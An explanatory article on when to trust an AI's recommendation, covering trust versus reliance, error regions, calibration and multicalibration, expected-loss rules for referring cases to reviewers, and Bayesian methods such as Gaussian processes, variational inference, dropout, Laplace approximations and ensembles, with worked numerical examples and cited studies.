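# Using Bayesian uncertainty to decide when to trust an AI's recommendation

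## What does it mean to trust an AI's recommendation in the right cases?

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI recommends an answer or an action and a person decides whether to follow it. For example, a doctor may read a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a programmer may accept or delete generated code. The person makes the final decision because they may catch the AI's mistakes, but that only works if they can tell, at least roughly, which recommendations are likely to be wrong. Bayesian probability is a mathematical method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. It gives the person a probability that a particular recommendation is right, which they can weigh against the consequences of a mistake.

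### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance means following the recommendation. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust a system but follow it because the job requires it. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an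 AI appropriately.

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both do harm, though under-reliance gets less attention. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

These definitions judge reliance by outcomes, so a person who follows a recommendation with a 99% chance of being right has over-relied if it turns out to be wrong, even though they decided well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this approach mixes up two separate difficulties: knowing how often the AI is right and choosing well given what one can see of the case. They measure reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare that with what an ideal decision-maker would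 do with the same information. Judging by outcomes is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers know the correct answers, but applying that standard to a person deciding in real time requires hindsight.

Experimenters also count over-reliance differently. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, the AI recommends the same answer, and the person keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed would count this as over-reliance. Another ten would exclude it, because nothing shows that the advice changed the person's mind. Over-reliance rates from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

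### Error regions

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of cases overall. Nine-tenths of its cases are similar to those it learned from, and it is wrong on 1% of these. These familiar cases account for 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the overall error rate of 0.05. The unfamiliar tenth must account for the other 0.041, so the AI is wrong on 0.041 ÷ 0.10 = 41% of unfamiliar cases.

| Kind of case | Cases per 1,000 | Errors | Error rate |
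|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The unfamiliar tenth is an error region, a set of similar inputs on which the AI is wrong much more often than on average. The calculation uses the law of total probability, which says that an overall rate is the average of the rates in each group, weighted by group size. The same law applies outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of American deaths in 2000, when about 0.9% of the whole population died, but 8.2% of those aged 75 or over.

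Real AI systems also have regions like this, though less clear-cut. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for them with two measures. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The unfamiliar tenth in the running example has a coverage of 41/50, or 82%, and an error ratio of 41/59, or about 0.69. The researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the curriculum standard each one tests, and flagged groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had one such group, which held 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together held 37.6%. Both models are long out of date, and their particular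 weak spots matter little now. It matters more that some of their errors clustered, and that most still lay outside the flagged groups.

Curriculum standards are labels already attached to the problems, but users of an AI seldom have such labels. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find the regions automatically. Their algorithm places cases in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, searches for regions where people should change their habit of following or ignoring the AI, and has a language model describe each region in words. The regions depend on how well both people and the AI perform, which is sensible because an AI that is wrong 41% of the time may still be worth following if the person would be wrong more often.

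### Raising trust and calibrating it

A vendor can truthfully advertise the AI in the running example as 95% accurate, and customers will then probably trust and follow it more. That is good for them on the 900 familiar cases but may well be bad on the 100 unfamiliar ones. Trust calibration instead aims to match trust to how likely the AI is to be right on the case at hand, which is about 99% for a familiar case and 59% for an unfamiliar one.

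In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) test whether confidence scores help people do this, and stress that the two aims are distinct. They cite an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy, or explanations of its predictions, made them accept its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. People did not become better at picking out the bad answers, but their decisions still improved, because with a gap that wide almost anything that increases reliance improves decisions.

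To describe the difference, Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability, and "functional specificity" for how much trust varies with the function the machine is performing. In the running example, someone who gives every recommendation 95% trust has the right overall level of trust but no functional specificity.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

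To move from an overall rate to a probability for one case, a person has to take account of what the case looks like. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

*Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) illustrates Bayes' rule with a blood test. A disease afflicts 2.5% of the population, so the prior is 0.025. The test detects 95% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. A positive result can be true or false, so its overall probability is 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975, or 0.0725. The posterior is 0.95 × 0.025 ÷ 0.0725, about 33%. Although the test is fairly accurate, a patient who tests positive probably does not have the disease, because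 there are so many more healthy people that false positives outnumber true ones. Ignoring the prior when interpreting the result is called the base rate fallacy.

The 82% coverage in the running example is also a posterior. A case picked at random has a 10% chance of being unfamiliar, and that chance rises to 82% once someone learns that the AI got the case wrong. When the unknown is a quantity, such as an error rate, the prior and posterior are distributions over its possible values rather than single numbers.

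### Calibrated confidence

Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses the example of a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, even though the system would classify both as probably healthy. The probabilities are useful for this decision only if they are calibrated.

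Calibration on average is a weak guarantee, however. Suppose the AI in the running example attaches "95% sure" to every answer and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. Of those cases, 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. The AI is right on 99% of the familiar cases and 59% of the unfamiliar ones, so its stated confidence is 4 points too low for the first group and 36 points too high for the second. These errors cancel in the average, so the AI would pass a check of overall calibration. But a user couldn't use its confidence to sort good recommendations from bad, because it is the same for every answer.

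A system's confidence can match its accuracy on average but not within particular groups of answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a program that predicts whether a language model's answers are correct, after calibrating it on each topic. Among computer-security answers to which the program gave 70–80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. The researchers then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Where it had, 50.0% were right, and where it had not, 90.6% were right, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

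That is one example, chosen to make a point. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) searched more widely, pairing 12 language models with four sets of test questions and looking for regions where confidence was consistently too high or too low. Some pairings showed much the same overconfidence everywhere. In 18 of the 48, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst region in those pairings held about two-fifths of the test cases on average. The models were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so the pattern in finished products could differ.

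One remedy is multicalibration, which requires confidence to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of groups as well as overall. It protects only the groups that somebody thought to include. It also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Rudner and Toner warn that a model calibrated on its test data may not stay calibrated under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Their example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. In the running example, if unfamiliar cases rose from a tenth of the total to half and the error rate on each kind stayed the same, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 21% while the display still read "95% sure".

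### Where Bayesian reasoning enters

Bayesian reasoning can help at three points, and they involve different people and different unknowns.

One place to use Bayesian uncertainty is inside the AI, to estimate how uncertain its own answer is. An ordinary neural network stores each parameter as a fixed number, while a Bayesian version treats each as a random variable with a range of plausible values. The uncertainty of a prediction then reflects both how much the predictions vary across those values (epistemic uncertainty) and the randomness of the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). Ideally, the unfamiliar tenth of cases would have high uncertainty. Rudner and Toner note that the exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, so developers approximate it and lose its guarantee of accuracy.

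Somebody outside the AI, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy it, has to estimate how often it fails. The hospital doesn't know the 41% figure, so it starts with a prior over possible error rates and revises it as test results come in. A test on 100 randomly chosen cases would include about ten unfamiliar ones, which is very little evidence about the kind of case the AI has trouble with.

Finally, the person using the AI has their own opinion and must decide how far to let the recommendation change it. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational Bayesian decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, works out how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the better expected result. Real people fall short of this benchmark. Good work at one of the three points does not make up for failure at another, because a user may ignore a well-calibrated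 probability, and even a careful user can be misled by a bad one.

### When errors are very costly

An error rate counts every mistake equally, whether the AI has misfiled an invoice or missed a tumour. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who follow a model where it is likely to err risk "catastrophic failures" in high-stakes decisions. The concern is older than current AI. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the crew of a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

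Language models have brought the problem into offices and clinics. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up, and warn of unsafe treatment plans and generated code with serious security holes. They also reviewed 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that people relying on AI without adequate checking accounted for a sustained share of the reports from 2015 to 2025. The database cannot show how often such reliance goes wrong, because nobody reports an unchecked answer that turns out to be correct.

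Error regions are dangerous because the cases where mistakes do the most harm may be concentrated in them. If a rare emergency is also the kind of case the AI has seldom encountered, a person who has watched it succeed on hundreds of routine cases will follow its recommendation despite a 41% chance of error. If one mistake could kill people, even the 1% error rate on familiar cases may be too high to accept without a check.

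## When does a recommendation deserve to be followed?

A person should follow an AI's recommendation when doing so has a lower expected loss than the alternatives. The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is. The obvious alternative is a review, in which the user or a more expert colleague works through the case and decides it. The expected loss of a review includes the time it takes and the harm from any mistakes the reviewer might make.

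### The rule

Let e be the posterior probability that the AI is wrong on this case, and C the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Following the recommendation costs nothing if it is right and C if it is wrong, so the expected loss is eC. Let c be the cost of a review and q the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. A review costs c whatever happens, and a further C with probability q, so its expected loss is c + qC. The person should follow the AI when

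eC < c + qC,

or, after dividing both sides by C, when

e < c/C + q.

The right-hand side is a threshold, the highest chance of error worth accepting without a review. It rises if reviews are expensive compared with mistakes or if reviewers are unreliable. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misplaced decimal point can turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

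The rule assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever makes it. It also assumes that the reviewer decides without seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer who does see it might learn from it or be misled by it, and either would change q.

In the running example, suppose a review costs 1, a mistake costs 100 and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases, whether familiar or unfamiliar. The threshold for the AI's chance of error is then 1/100 + 0.10 = 0.11. The AI's chance of error is 0.01 on a familiar case and 0.41 on an unfamiliar one, so the person should follow its recommendation on the familiar case and ask for a review on the unfamiliar one.

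| Policy | Loss per familiar case | Loss per unfamiliar case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 1 | 41 | 5.0 |
| Review every case | 11 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Review only unfamiliar cases | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |

Reviewing every case is the worst of the three policies, even though it seems cautious. On the 900 familiar cases, it replaces an AI that is wrong 1% of the time with a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, and it adds the cost of the review.

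### Very high stakes

As C grows, c/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches q. If q is 0.1, the threshold is 0.11 when a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, and 0.1001 when it costs 10,000 times as much. When a mistake would be catastrophic, the cost of a review hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the person or the AI is less likely to err. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) leaves out the cost of review and arrives at the same rule, handing the case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. In that paper the expert's reliability can change over time, so the same case might go to the expert one month and to the model the next.

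Sending a familiar case to this reviewer therefore makes a mistake ten times more likely, however terrible that mistake would be. Someone who cannot accept a 1% chance of disaster needs a better reviewer, more evidence, or a way to postpone the decision or limit the damage.

The reviewer also has to be more accurate than the AI on the cases that get referred. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. Their system referred 44% of days to a simulated reviewer, and on those days the model would have been right about 93% of the time. A reviewer with 90% accuracy therefore lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

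### Chow's reject option

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. A smudged letter could be an O or a Q, and the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should refuse to guess, which is now called the reject option. Researchers usually cite Chow's 1970 paper for it, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) do in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, but Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, had already treated character recognition as a problem of minimising expected loss. According to Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, the 1957 paper derived the best rule both for a fixed penalty for each rejection and for a cap on how many cases the machine may reject. The 1970 paper added a formula linking the error rate to the rejection rate.

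With a fixed rejection loss, Chow's rule is to reject a case when the best available answer has a higher expected loss. Setting the rejection loss to c + qC gives the rule above. Chow's version doesn't model what happens to a case after it is rejected. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes later work on "learning to defer" that separates the fee for consulting an expert from the loss when the expert is wrong, which makes it harder to overlook that a referred case can still go wrong.

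### Gathering more information

A person can often find out more before accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A doctor can order another scan, and a programmer can run the generated code on some test inputs.

Suppose an automatic check flags 90% of the AI's wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones. On an unfamiliar case, where e is 0.41, it raises a flag with probability 0.41 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.428. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is wrong is then 0.369 ÷ 0.428, or about 86%. If the check raises no flag, the chance falls to 0.041 ÷ 0.572, or about 7%, which is below the threshold of 11%. So the person should send flagged cases for review and follow the AI on the rest. Assuming the reviewer still errs 10% of the time on flagged cases, the expected loss is 0.428 × 11 for the reviews plus 0.041 × 100 for the errors the check misses, or about 8.8. Without the check, the best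 choice was a review, with an expected loss of 11. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by about 2.2, and the person should use it if running it adds less than that.

Information is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision, so the same check has no value on a familiar case. A flag raises e from 1% to about 8%, which is still under the threshold, so the person would follow the AI whatever the result.

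A perfect check would cut the expected loss on a familiar case from 0.01C to 0.01(c + 0.10C), because only the 1% of cases with wrong answers would go to the reviewer. That saves 0.89 when C is 100, and about 9,000 when C is a million. So when the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a very accurate check can be worth a great deal, even though an ordinary review would make things worse.

Developers can give AI agents the same calculation to decide when to interrupt their users. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists possible answers to a question, estimates how much hearing the answer would improve its final choice on average, and asks only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. The usual alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a set level. Dong and colleagues compared both approaches, and some simpler ones, on guessing games, medical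 diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, but a single confidence level has the same weakness with any model, because it doesn't reflect how much a right answer matters. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

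Those value estimates came from the language model itself. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents more strictly, using planning problems that a conventional solver can solve exactly. The solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) uses this kind of calculation to define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under one's current beliefs. In the running example, where the choice is between following the recommendation and reviewing it, a familiar case has an uncertainty of 1 and an unfamiliar case 11. The automatic check reduces the unfamiliar case's uncertainty to 8.8 on average, and that expected reduction is the value of the information.

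Some standard statistical measures are special cases of this definition. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to give a probability for every outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, uncertainty is the Shannon entropy. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty if they have different decisions to make.

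Bickford Smith and colleagues want this view to replace the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers use each word for several quantities, and so confuse randomness in the world with a model's estimate of it. They divide uncertainty into a part that unlimited further data would remove and a part that would remain. The division depends on the loss, the learning method and the way of gathering data. For a doctor, a thousand more scans from other patients may remove different uncertainties than one biopsy of this patient. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating how much uncertainty a realistic amount would remove.

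### Why the spread doesn't affect the choice

When the AI's error rate on a kind of case is uncertain, e is the mean of the posterior distribution over possible rates. In a single decision with fixed losses, only this mean matters, not the spread of the distribution. The expected loss at any given error rate is that rate times C, so averaging over the possible rates gives the mean rate times C.

Suppose a person uses two AIs and follows a recommendation only if its chance of being wrong is below 11%. Thousands of tests have shown that the first AI is wrong in 8% of cases. The second is new, and on the evidence so far there is an 80% chance that its error rate is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 32%. Its mean error rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 32%, which is also 8%. The next recommendation from each AI therefore has an 8% chance of being wrong, and the person should follow both, even though the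 second AI's error rate is less certain.

The spread does affect whether to run more tests. The first AI's error rate is already known. For the second, there is a 20% chance that testing would reveal a rate of 32%. The hospital or firm using it would then switch to reviews and save 32 − 11 = 21 per case. The expected saving is 0.20 × 21 = 4.2 per case, or 4,200 over the next thousand cases, so the hospital or firm should pay at most 4,200 to learn the true rate.

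Health economists make the same distinction. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, studied a new Alzheimer's drug whose trial had lasted only 24 weeks, leaving its longer-term effect in doubt. They argue that the choice of treatment should depend on expected benefit alone, and that the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty around that benefit is to value further research. Their argument applies less well to an AI used repeatedly, because one unknown error rate affects every case and the failures can accumulate.

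### Disputed losses and scarce reviewers

C can be hard to quantify. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (Keller, Parent and Pasanisi, 2010) notes that engineers often have to assess risks without knowing the costs, either because the decision-maker hasn't supplied them or because they are hard to work out. Leaving costs out doesn't avoid the problem. The paper shows that one common default method is equivalent to assuming a particular cost function that nobody chose. Similarly, if reviewers never err, an office rule such as "check anything below 90% confidence" implies that a mistake is exactly ten times as costly as a review.

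People who disagree about C may still agree about what to do. In the running example, reviewing unfamiliar cases and following the AI on familiar ones is the best policy for any C above about 3.2, so a hospital and a patient could differ a thousandfold on C and still choose the same policy. This is because the reviewer is fallible. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be 1/C, and a familiar case would be worth reviewing if C were 200 but not if it were 50.

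The C in Yu and colleagues' rule has to be set for the particular mistake a recommendation could turn out to be, because some mistakes can do much more harm than others. In the salmon study, a missed hot day counted as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, the rule therefore refers a prediction of safe water if its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of dangerous warmth only if it exceeds 33%.

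If reviewers don't have time for every case that crosses the threshold, the best policy is to rank the cases by how much a review would save, eC − c − qC, and work down the list. In the running example, each review of an unfamiliar case saves 30. If there is time to review only 50 of the 100, the average loss is 3.5 rather than 2.0. Ranking by e alone would give the same result here because every mistake causes the same loss, but when losses differ, a case with a modest chance of a terrible error can warrant review first. Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold on expected loss is still the best kind of rule when an organisation states no cost of review and instead fixes the share of cases the AI must handle or the risk it will tolerate on them.

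### Reviewers who fail on the same cases

The reviewer's error rate was set at 10% for every case, which is generous because unfamiliar cases may be hard for people too. Suppose the reviewer is still wrong on 10% of cases overall, but on 45% of the unfamiliar ones. Reviewing an unfamiliar case then has an expected loss of 1 + 45 = 46, compared with 41 for following the AI. The policy that seemed to have an average loss of 2.0 would have one of 5.5, which is worse than never reviewing anything.

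So q, like e, has to be the probability of error on this kind of case. These two probabilities are enough to choose between the two answers. The choice doesn't depend on whether the AI and the reviewer tend to be wrong on the same cases, because the person acts on only one answer, but this matters a great deal when somebody tries to combine the answers. To measure what reviewers contribute, Lonkar recommends recording which of the AI's errors they correct, which they let through, and which correct outputs they needlessly change.

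### Bad estimates of the AI's error

The least reliable number in the rule is often e. An AI that displays "95% sure" beside every answer implies an e of 0.05 everywhere, which is below the threshold of 0.11. A person who believed it would follow every recommendation and lose 5.0 per case instead of 2.0. However, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that a wrong probability increases the loss only when it leads to a different action. Estimating the AI's error on unfamiliar cases at 25% instead of 41% would change nothing, because both are above the threshold, but an estimate of 10% would add 30 to the loss on each of them.

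This is harder when the stakes are high and reviewers are very reliable, because the threshold then falls to a level where data are scarce. Yu and colleagues combined six signals to predict their model's errors. The combination ranked days by risk slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but using it to decide referrals produced a higher loss, at 0.567 reviews per day against 0.416. For predictions of safe water, the decision depended on whether the risk was above or below 1%, and the data for estimating that risk included only about 100 errors.

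Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against trusting a model based on its uncertainty alone, because the model calculates that uncertainty from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. One precaution is to set a fallback in advance. Yu and colleagues' system assumes at least a 50% risk of error whenever the inputs look very different from the training data. When they applied it to ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, it referred every day's case to a reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, this had the lowest cost of the methods they tried at eight of the stations, but referring every case saves little work.

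Language models increasingly make the referral decision themselves. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models that had to predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then either act on each prediction or refer the case to a person. Their referral rates implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. The researchers also supplied accuracy figures and told some models that a mistake was four times as bad as a referral, so they should act only when at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose correctly between acting and referring 64% of the time, or 79% when it could reason at length first. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was almost always correct, even on a type of task not included in the training. When the researchers then removed the accuracy figures,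 it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

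## How does a Bayesian model estimate its own uncertainty?

The decision rule requires the probability that the AI is wrong on a given case. A Bayesian model calculates this probability by averaging the forecasts of many models that fit the training data. Two models can fit the same data equally well and still give different answers on a new case. Ordinary training keeps only one of them, so the user never sees the disagreement.

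### Averaging over models

A neural network turns an input x, such as a scan, into a probability for each possible answer y. The probabilities depend on the network's weights w, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Bayesian training starts with a prior over all possible weights and uses the training data D to turn it into a posterior, p(w | D). The forecast for a new case is the posterior predictive distribution:

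p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The integral is a weighted average, in which the forecast from each possible set of weights counts in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, a program approximates it by drawing S sets of weights from the posterior and averaging their forecasts:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S)].

If three sampled networks assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% to a tumour, the forecast is their average, 70%. Drawing four times as many samples roughly halves the sampling error, but doesn't correct errors in the posterior, which can be badly wrong if no available set of weights describes the world well.

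### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is the easiest Bayesian model to picture. It puts a prior on the unknown function directly, without any weights, and treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related, and usually this falls with the distance between them. After one exact measurement at x₁, the variance at another input x is

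k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² ÷ k(x₁, x₁).

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, the kernel is exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, and the measured value is 2.

| Distance from the measurement | Predicted value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The model is certain at the measured point, and by a distance of 3 it has returned almost completely to the prior. The kernel determines how quickly this happens. A kernel that relates distant inputs too strongly produces too little uncertainty between measurements. The variance formula also doesn't include the measured value, so if the kernel is fixed, a surprising measurement doesn't make the model less certain.

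The standard exact calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes eight times as long. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) therefore used Gaussian processes only on small problems, as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. The comparison makes sense because a Bayesian neural network turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide.

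### Approximating a network's posterior

Applying Bayes' rule to a network requires dividing by p(D), the probability of the data averaged over every possible set of weights. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to avoid this calculation. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves randomly through the space of weights, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It is nearly exact but too slow for large networks. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution that resembles the posterior.

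In variational inference, the developer usually gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Training then adjusts the means and widths to bring the resulting distribution, q(w), as close as possible to the posterior, p(w | D), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log[q(w) ÷ p(w | D)] over weights drawn from q. The unknown p(D) only adds a constant to this average, so minimizing it doesn't require knowing p(D). Storing a mean and a width for each weight doubles the number of parameters, and each forecast requires S runs of the network.

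The method is Bayesian because it has an explicit prior and tries to approximate the posterior, but the simple distribution it uses may have the wrong shape. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that a large network's posterior has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. The usual variational methods approximate only the area around one peak, so they miss the disagreement between peaks and underestimate the uncertainty.

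Monte Carlo dropout needs less work because many developers already train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input S times and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty, so a network that already uses dropout needs no extra training. Its inventors interpreted it as variational inference over random on–off patterns, but *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) notes that later papers found the approximation can be very poor. The dropout rate is also a problem because it controls both how strongly dropout restrains the network in training and how much uncertainty the network reports.

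The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. Training with a standard penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior, and the method measures how sharply the log of the posterior curves downwards there. It then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature. A sharp peak means that the data determine the weights closely, so the Gaussian is narrow. For a single weight, a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

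For a million weights, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so developers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers compute from the input into the final scores. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports timings for several versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Predictions for the test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with a last-layer Laplace approximation and 100 seconds with a simplified approximation covering every layer. The last-layer version also took 23 seconds to set up. Because it is Bayesian only in the last layer, it assumes that the features are exactly right.

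### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble is several copies of a network, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The ensemble's forecast is the average of their forecasts. Ensembles often have five networks, which take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

Critics say that ensembling isn't Bayesian because an ordinary ensemble has no explicit prior, and nothing ensures that its random starting points lead to solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Defenders reply that separately trained networks tend to reach different peaks of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, that an ensemble therefore approximates the Bayesian average. On this view, five networks from five peaks can represent the posterior better than a hundred samples from around one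 peak.

Pearce and colleagues tried to resolve this by changing how the networks are trained. Instead of penalising weights for being far from zero, as standard training often does, they drew a random set of weights from the prior for each network and penalised the network for moving away from that set. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that the resulting distribution has the right centre but generally too little spread. The spread is correct for weights that the training data do not constrain but that can still affect new forecasts. This is encouraging for unfamiliar cases, where such weights may matter most, but real networks only partly satisfy the assumptions.

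Osband and colleagues prefer to judge a method by its forecasts rather than by whether it contains a distribution over weights. They attached a small extra network, the epinet, to an ordinary image classifier and fed it random numbers to vary the forecasts. The combined model gave better joint forecasts (forecasts for several cases at once) than an ensemble of 100 networks, and had fewer parameters than two of those networks. A user needs the spread of forecasts to be large when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee that. Ensembles have generally done better in benchmarks than the more formally Bayesian approximations.

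### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Averaging the forecasts hides how much they differ. An average of 50% may mean that every sampled model gives 50%, or that half the models give nearly 0% and the other half nearly 100%.

Entropy is a way to tell these apart. The entropy of a forecast is H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. With two possible answers, a 50–50 forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 forecast has about 0.08 bits. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged forecast, and it splits exactly into two parts:

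predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the sampled models' individual predictions. Mutual information is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the expected entropy. It measures how much uncertainty about the answer would disappear, on average, if one learned which weights were right.

| Sampled models | Averaged forecast | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
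|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

Researchers commonly treat expected entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The AI has a 50% chance of being wrong in both rows, so neither answer deserves much trust. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately.

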